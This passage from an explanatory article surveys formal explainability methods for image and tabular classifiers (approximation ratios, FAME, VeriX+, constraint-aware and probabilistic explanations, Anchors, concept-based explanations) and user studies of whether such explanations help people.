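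In a further test, they listed 100 contrastive examples for each image. For one traffic sign, the 100 sets averaged 59 pixels but together contained only 160 different pixels. If the sets were all close to the average size, at most two of them could be disjoint, and the linear-programming method could then prove a lower bound of at most 3. An explanation of 300 pixels would have a ratio of at least 100. Collecting the 100 examples took about four minutes for the traffic sign and about two hours for MNIST images.

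### Shrinking the network first

Replacing the network with a smaller one can also make proofs faster. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, merge units that behave similarly and add a margin of error large enough to cover the difference. Any explanation of the merged network is then an explanation of the original. If the merged network is too imprecise to determine whether a pixel can be left free to vary, the program separates some of the units and tries again. The merged network starts with 10% of the original number of units and grows in steps of 10%.

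A toy network with three inputs and three hidden units illustrates the idea. When only the third input is fixed, the winning class's score stays between 37 and 55 and the other class's between 8 and 22, so this input alone is an explanation. Merging all three hidden units widens the calculated ranges to 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the program cannot confirm the explanation. Merging only two of the units restores the original ranges, so the proof succeeds on a network still smaller than the original.

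The researchers tested this on three networks.

| Network | Allowed change | Average time, original network | Average time, merged network | Average explanation at the time limit, original | Average explanation at the time limit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven hidden layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
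| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

The time limits for the last two columns were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Merging makes the explanations smaller only because the search gets further within the time limit. Bassan and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same explanation if allowed to finish, but they do not compare its size with the minimum.

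The CIFAR-10 explanations allow each free pixel value to change by at most 0.001, which is less than the difference between neighbouring shades in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004). The explanations therefore guarantee nothing about any other value that such an image file could store for those pixels. Bassan and colleagues chose this limit because they found that the network was not very robust.

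Small increases in the limit can make explanations much larger. In a separate test on MNIST, the average explanation had 59 pixels with a limit of 0.007, 153 with 0.010 and 219 with 0.012. Comparing explanation sizes from different papers therefore means little unless the papers use the same limit.

### How FAME measures a gap

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) combines fast, approximate proofs with attacks. Bassan and Katz co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 one. *FAME* compares its method with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses the exact verifier Marabou and tries to free pixels in batches.

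Testing pixels one at a time does not show that they can all be freed together, because two pixels that are harmless alone may form a contrastive pair. FAME avoids this problem by calculating how much, at most, each freed pixel could reduce the original class's lead over each rival class. A batch is safe to free if, for every rival, the sum of these reductions stays within that lead.

In the paper's example, the leads over two rival classes are 10 and 20. Pixel 1 could use up 2 and 8 of these, pixel 2 could use up 7 and 4, and pixel 3 could use up 3 and 3. FAME ranks pixels by the larger percentage of a lead each could use up and starts with the lowest, which is pixel 3 at 30%, followed by pixel 1 at 40%. Together they use up 5 and 11, so FAME can free both. Adding pixel 2 would bring the first total to 12, above the lead of 10, so pixel 2 stays in the explanation for now. FAME then recalculates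 the contributions with tighter limits on how many more pixels may vary, which often lets it free others.

The result may include pixels that an exact verifier could remove. To estimate how many, FAME frees each remaining pixel together with all those already free and runs a fast attack. If the attack changes the network's answer, that pixel must stay. Any other pixel might still be removable, and the number of such pixels is the worst-case gap to a minimal explanation. VeriX+ then checks those pixels exactly.

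| Network | FAME's explanation | Worst-case gap | Explanation after the exact check | VeriX+ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 224.4 | 280.2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 113.5 | 159.8 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 332.7 | 313.4 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 322.4 | 338.3 |

(All figures are average numbers of features.)

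The worst-case gap was usually far too pessimistic. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the attacks left about 220 features in doubt, and the exact check removed none of them. The attack took only one step in the direction of the gradient, so a stronger attack would probably have confirmed more features and reduced the measured gap.

FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per image on average, compared with 14 to 185 seconds for VeriX+ alone. With the exact check, the total was 9 to 138 seconds. FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller ones.

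These networks were small. The two fully connected ones had 20 hidden units, half as many as the networks in the 2022 experiments. The allowed change was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, whereas Bassan and Katz let each pixel take any value.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network that had been trained to resist attacks and had two residual blocks, in which some connections skip layers. They let each colour value change by up to 2 out of 255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME's first round freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated recalculation raised this to 476, taking an average of 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor.

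The paper then gives a lower average of 241 free pixels for the complete program, which is odd because the extra steps should only free more. The two averages may cover different sets of images. The explanations would average about 548 or 783 pixels, more than half the image in either case. No exact check was possible, so it is unknown how far these explanations are from minimal.

### A minimal explanation can be far from the minimum

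FAME's gap is the number of pixels that might still be removable from the explanation FAME has found, whereas Bassan and Katz's ratio compares the explanation found with every other possible one, including those that use entirely different pixels. An explanation with a gap of zero can therefore still be much larger than the minimum.

The order in which a program tries to free pixels affects how far a minimal explanation exceeds the smallest possible one. In the MNIST tests of Bassan and colleagues, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program started with the pixels that affected the network least, and 231 when it followed the image's ordinary pixel order. If all the runs finished, both sets of explanations were minimal, but the second set still averaged at least 1.5 times the minimum size, because the smallest possible explanations average no more than 153 pixels.

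VeriX+ gives similar evidence. Its explanations for the convolutional MNIST network averaged 160 pixels, while combining FAME with VeriX+ brought the average down to 114. The explanations from VeriX+ alone were therefore, on average, at least 1.4 times the minimum size. Neither comparison gives an upper limit on the gap, since the smaller explanations may also be far from the minimum.

FAME's attacks do not provide that limit either, although each successful attack finds a contrastive example. For the fully connected MNIST network, an average image has about 559 free pixels. Attacks confirm that about 181 of the other 225 must be in any explanation that uses only those 225, so FAME's explanation is at most 1.24 times as large as the smallest explanation it contains.

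But an explanation may also use some of the 559 free pixels. Each successful attack proves only that those 559 and one more pixel form a contrastive example. All 181 of these sets contain the same 559 pixels, so any one of the 559 hits every set. The lower bound on the smallest explanation's size is then 1, and the ratio is 225. Smaller contrastive examples may lie inside these sets, but the attack moves all the free pixels at once and does not isolate them. A better bound would require sets that overlap much less.

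## What an approximate explanation can be relied on for

The approximation ratio measures only how close an explanation's set of features is to the smallest possible size. A reader may also want the features to guarantee the answer, none of them to be superfluous, and the explanation to teach a person something true and useful.

| Property | If the upper search finishes | If time runs out first |
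|---|---|---|
| The features guarantee the answer | Yes | Yes |
| No feature is superfluous | Yes | Untested features may be superfluous |
| The set is close to the smallest | Within the proven ratio, if there is one | Within the proven ratio, if there is one |
| A person learns something true and useful | Unknown | Unknown |

### What a larger explanation is still good for

Bassan and Katz argue that people can use "slightly larger explanations that can be discovered much more quickly". A larger explanation gives a narrower guarantee, but an equally certain one. If an explanation of a digit has 90 pixels, no change to the other 694 can change the network's answer. A minimum explanation of 60 pixels would give the same guarantee for 724 pixels.

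An explanation's size hardly matters for some purposes. If an engineer wants to prove that dirt on the wall behind a traffic sign cannot change the sign's classification, any explanation that contains no wall pixels is enough.

Superfluous features can mislead anyone who reads the explanation as a list of what mattered. In the classifier with weights 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, the set {1,2,3,5} is an explanation, but feature 5 never affects the answer. A search that runs out of time, as most of the MNIST runs did in 2022, therefore gives a valid guarantee but not a reliable list of the features that matter.

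Even a minimum explanation can mislead readers about the features it leaves out. The same classifier has three minimum explanations, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,3,4}. Someone who sees only the first might conclude that feature 4 is irrelevant, although it appears in both of the others.

There can be a very large number of alternative explanations. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) describes a case in which each minimal contrastive example is a pair of features, and no two pairs share a feature. Every minimal explanation then takes one feature from each pair, so 20 pairs give 2²⁰ explanations, or about a million, each with 20 features and a ratio of 1. The list of 20 pairs is far more informative here than any one explanation, because it shows which features can replace each other.

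### A perfect ratio for a useless explanation

A classifier could take 784 pixels, each black or white, and output "odd" or "even" according to the number of white ones. Changing any one pixel changes the output, so every pixel is a contrastive singleton and the only explanation is the whole image. The lower bound and the size of the explanation are both 784, so their ratio is 1.

This explanation has the first three properties in full, but it is the same for every image, so a reader learns nothing from it about a particular image. One sentence about counting white pixels would explain every answer, but a set of pixels cannot express it. The majority vote of 101 features was the opposite case, since its explanation was minimum but the lower bound was 0. The ratio measures how well the search did. Judging whether an explanation is worth reading also requires looking at its size and content.

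Real networks have a milder form of the same problem. If one oddly coloured pixel in the sky can change the network's prediction from "ship" to "truck", every explanation of "ship" must include that pixel, and a better search cannot remove it. The grey specks at the edge of the handwritten 6 were such pixels. An image with hundreds of them has no short explanation.

One can reply that the explanation should describe what the network responds to, even though that may have little to do with what makes a 6 a 6. If the network depends on a speck at the edge of the image, an explanation that omits the speck would be false, and a developer would want to know about that dependence.

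That reply is correct, but a list of pixels leaves out much of what the developer needs. It doesn't distinguish a pixel where any change would alter the answer from one where only one colour in sixteen million would. The altered image the verifier found is more informative because it shows which change was needed and what the network answered instead. It also shows whether the change could plausibly happen, whereas a guarantee over the full range of pixel values covers implausible changes too.

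### Guarantees for plausible inputs

Neither of the usual allowed ranges matches the inputs a network will receive. The full range of pixel values includes images that resemble static. A small interval around each pixel's original value excludes most of those, but it also excludes ordinary images, such as one where a shadow falls across a sign and changes many pixels by a large amount.

A third option is to state which combinations of values can occur. Let φ(x) be true when the input x is plausible. A set E is then an explanation if

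∀x ∈ R: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E) and φ(x) → N(x) = c

This amounts to ignoring what the classifier does on impossible inputs. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that explanations that ignore the constraints on which inputs are possible can be needlessly long, because they repeat facts the constraints already imply.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) proved in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the hitting-set theorem still holds if explanations and contrastive examples obey the same limits. The limits can shorten explanations but not lengthen them, because every ordinary explanation contains one that is valid under the limits. They can make the smallest contrastive examples larger but not smaller, because every contrastive example that obeys the limits contains an ordinary one.

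In the parity example, limits on which inputs can occur shorten the explanation and rule out two of the three single-feature contrastive examples. Three features a, b and c are all 1, and the classifier answers "odd". Without limits, changing any one feature changes the answer, so each feature is a contrastive example by itself and the only explanation is {a,b,c}. Now suppose that a and b are always equal. Neither can change alone, and changing both leaves the answer odd, so {c} is the only minimal contrastive example and the only minimal explanation. Someone who kept using the three original contrastive examples would calculate that an explanation needs at least 3 features, when it needs only 1.

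Yu and colleagues also wrote a program that learns the limits from data, as if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training records. On new records, the rules held more than 99% of the time on average. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation and the smallest contrastive example for some of their classifiers. A binarized network is a neural network in which each weight can take only two values, a decision list is a chain of if-then-else rules, and boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

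| Dataset and classifier | Explanation, no rules | Explanation, with rules | Contrastive example, no rules | Contrastive example, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records), binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Recidivism, decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |

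An average above 2 means that some inputs have no plausible singleton or pair. Bassan and Katz's lower bound is 0 for these inputs, so the restriction that shortens explanations also removes the evidence that they are close to the minimum.

The guarantee also holds only if the rules are true. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a decision list predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000. It predicts a low income for a separated man whose record has "not in family" under relationship. Without rules, the explanation is his marital status, relationship and sex. One rule, learned from a few records, is that every man outside a family is separated. Using this rule removes marital status from the explanation. But a married man who lives apart from his family breaks the rule, and the list would predict a high income for him. Yu and colleagues' program therefore reports which rules each explanation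 depends on, so that a person can reject bad rules.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that such rules are usually unknown and that inferring them is a major difficulty. The experiments above used tables with named columns, but for photographs nobody has a short list of rules that separates plausible arrangements of pixels from implausible ones.

### Guarantees that hold most of the time

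Another way to get shorter explanations is to accept some exceptions. Under this definition, a set E is good enough if

P(N(z) = c, given that zᵢ = vᵢ for every i in E) ≥ δ

where z is a random input and δ is a chosen probability such as 0.95. This changes the first of the four properties, whereas Bassan and Katz's approximation leaves it alone and gives up only the third.

A rare flip shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a network classifies a colour photograph as "ship", and E is a set of 400 pixels. With those pixels fixed, the answer stays "ship" unless pixel p, which is not in E, takes one particular colour out of 16,777,216. If p's colour is chosen uniformly at random, the answer stays the same with probability 0.99999994, so E counts as an approximate explanation for any δ that anyone would choose.

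A program that tests E on 10,000 random alterations has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of trying that colour, and it would need about 11.6 million alterations for an even chance. Every strict explanation must contain p, because p is a contrastive singleton. E omits p, so it is not a strict explanation, and one altered image is enough to prove this. Adding p to E produces a strict explanation.

How far E can be relied on depends on where the changes come from. E is practically certain to hold under random noise but useless against an attacker who can choose the colour. The probability that it holds also depends on the assumed distribution of colours. If the colour that flips the prediction is pure white, an overexposed photograph may well contain it. Hard-to-find flips also occur in practice. In the 2017 one-pixel attacks on VGG16, for example, a guided search succeeded about four times as often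 as random trials.

For simple classifiers, a program can calculate the probability exactly instead of estimating it. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) does this for decision trees and a few other types. On a set of tumour records, explanations averaging 5.3 features guaranteed the answer, while those averaging 3.0 features preserved it with a probability of about 95%. Someone who has to read hundreds of explanations may find dropping two features out of five worth a 5% risk. However, it is harder to judge whether a feature can be removed under this definition, because adding features can lower the probability. Bassan and colleagues (2026) point out that finding even a minimal explanation of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees, although finding a minimal strict explanation is easy.

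Anchors, one of the best-known explanation programs, relies on sampling and works with any classifier. It tries altered versions of an input and searches for a rule, such as "these three words are present", under which the classifier's answer almost always stays the same. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced the forerunner of Anchors, which judged a rule by its precision, the share of matching inputs that get the same answer, and its coverage, the share of inputs the rule applies to.

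The developers of Anchors described its rules as sufficient, so that changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that a verifier should then be able to confirm that the rules are explanations. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) had already tested Anchors this way, along with LIME, the tool that Bassan and Katz used to rank pixels. The table gives the share of explanations that failed because some input matched the listed features but got a different answer.

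| Dataset | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Compas | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German | 99.7% | 85.3% |

An explanation could pass the test and still include superfluous features. On the German data, 14.7% of LIME's explanations were correct, but only 0.1% were also minimal.

These figures partly result from the strict standard. A single exception, however rare, fails an explanation, and LIME was designed to rank features rather than to find sufficient sets. Some exceptions are also impossible inputs, and Yu and colleagues found that the measured correctness of both programs could improve significantly when they used rules to exclude such inputs. But Anchors also has trouble by its own standard, since *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites a formal analysis in which Anchors' estimates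 of precision were unrealistically high.

Marques-Silva and colleagues use sampling differently, asking only that an explanation hold for every input in a fixed sample. A program can check this quickly without access to the network's inner workings. In their example, an input has four features, all equal to 1, and the answer is 1. In a sample of seven inputs, every input with feature 1 equal to 1 also gets the answer 1, so {1} is an explanation. But the full set of 16 inputs includes (1,0,1,1), which gets the answer 0. Feature 2 is therefore a singleton that can't be found from the sample, and the true minimal explanations are {1,2} and {2,4}.

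Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based explanations optimistic because a new input can refute them. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) adds that these explanations can lack global coherence. For example, the explanation of a "yes" prediction and that of a "no" prediction might both apply to the same new input.

### Networks trained to output their own explanations

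All these methods explain a network that already exists. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead trained networks to produce an explanation along with each answer. The network has a second output that gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside the explanation altered. The training penalises the network for changing its answer and for including many features in the explanation.

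The researchers altered the other features in three ways: they ran an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.12, substituted random values, and substituted a fixed value, which for digits was black. They compared their networks with ordinary ones explained by Anchors and by SIS, another program that searches for small sufficient sets. The table gives the results for MNIST digits. The last three columns show how often the answer stayed the same under each test.

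| Method | Average share of pixels in the set | Attack | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 2.4% | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Network trained against the attack | 1.4% | 99.3% | – | – |
| Network trained with random values | 0.7% | – | 99.1% | – |
| Network trained with black pixels | 23.7% | – | – | 96.5% |

The same Anchors sets passed 97.5% of the attack tests but 16.1% of the tests with black pixels. Calling some features "enough" for an answer therefore means little without saying what happens to the other features.

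The tiny sets are also less impressive than they look, because their size may mostly reflect the network's resistance to the attack it was trained against. A set of 1.4% is about 11 of 784 pixels, while proven explanations of digits often have more than a hundred. If a network gives the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 0.12, even the empty set is an explanation over that range, and training against the attack makes a network more stable in this way. Anchors and SIS were used on networks without such training.

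No verifier checked the sets, and a failed attack doesn't prove a set correct, so 99.3% is an upper limit on the share of true explanations. On ImageNet photographs, the sets averaged 0.46% of the pixels, and 81% of the sets survived the attack, so about one in five was definitely wrong. Anchors' sets were far larger, at 20% of the pixels, and 89% survived.

The trained network produced an ImageNet explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with two minutes for Anchors. This speed came with a drop in accuracy of 4.7 percentage points on ImageNet and 2 points on CIFAR-10. The explanation is a good guess, which a verifier could then test if the network is small enough.

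### Explanations made of concepts

Even a short, correct list of pixels may be hard to interpret. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts such as "harbour" and "forest" instead of pixels. A network represents an image internally as a long list of numbers, and the paper assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. It finds the directions with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and erases a concept by changing the numbers so that they have no component in that direction.

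An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the network's answer when all the others are erased. A contrastive example is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer. For some pictures of ships, the network still answered "ship" when every concept except "harbour" was erased.

With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. Testing a set then takes only one run of the network. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it, so the guarantee holds only if the assumption does. The guarantee also covers only erasures. An altered pixel could change the network's internal numbers in some other way, so the set {harbour} does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same under a one-pixel attack.

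The large number of explanations is again a problem. One of the search programs found averages of 88, 548, 714 and 10,234 minimal explanations per image in four groups of images. For correctly classified cars, the average fell from 548 to 92 when the researchers erased concepts by another method, so the explanations depend on the erasure method as well as the network. But a few explanations were much more common than the rest, and ten or fewer usually included at least one for every image in a group.

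Some of the most common sets were strange, such as {fairy} and {coal} for satellite pictures of cropland, and {boat, sausage, wreck, sea} for ships. Like meaningless pixels, these may be a sign that the network relies on something irrelevant. But they could also come from errors in translating between the network's internal numbers and CLIP's. Canizales and colleagues suggest such errors as a possible reason why one type of network had more implausible explanations. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant, so these results do not show whether people find the explanations helpful.

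### Whether explanations help people

Bassan and Katz write that their explanations are "more useful to humans" and that bundles of pixels are easier to understand than single pixels. They base this on their own inspection of sample images. The 2026 paper by Bassan and colleagues cites three earlier studies in which people predicted a model's answers better from sufficient or contrastive sets than from importance scores. One was the original study of Anchors, a method whose rules often fail verification, so an explanation can help people without being strictly correct.

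The most direct evidence on superfluous details comes from Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They taught 99 people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti by invented rules. Participants saw two examples of each kind with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations. Some explanations were complete, some left out details that made no difference, some merged alternatives into one item such as "water or mud", and some did both.

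Merging made people more accurate than the complete explanations did. Leaving out irrelevant details had no significant effect on accuracy, but people who received explanations with both changes answered faster. Participants did not rate the simplified explanations as more useful. These results give some support to bundles and to minimal explanations, although the group that had only the irrelevant details removed included only about 15 people. The explanations also used familiar words and short rules, which are much easier to read than a scatter of pixels.

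Explanations can also help people predict what a classifier will do. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants inferred a text classifier's answers from concepts found by a new method. They were right 98% of the time for beer reviews and 87% for news articles, compared with 83% and 78% for an older concept method. Participants can do well on a test like this if the explanation reveals the classifier's answer, so the results do not show that they could tell when the classifier was wrong.

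*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, with 705 participants. A concept bottleneck model first predicts which concepts are present, then computes its answer from those alone. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on eight of every ten items.

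| Help given | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task compared with the answer alone. They did raise accuracy from 55% to 68% on the emails that the model misjudged. For the sparrows, people who changed at least one concept reached 86%, significantly more than the 79% with the answer alone. But about a third of the people who could change concepts never did, and those who did may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues conclude that such explanations help mainly when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people engage with them.

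Experts may ignore the model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts reported giving little weight to its predictions and changed its concepts less often as the study went on.

The defence of meaningless pixels was that they reveal what a network depends on, but this is useful only if people notice when it depends on the wrong thing. *When more precision is worse* (2026) tested something close to this with explanations that sometimes suggested an AI system had used the background of a scene as well as the relevant part. The participants did not seem to care whether the system had used the background.
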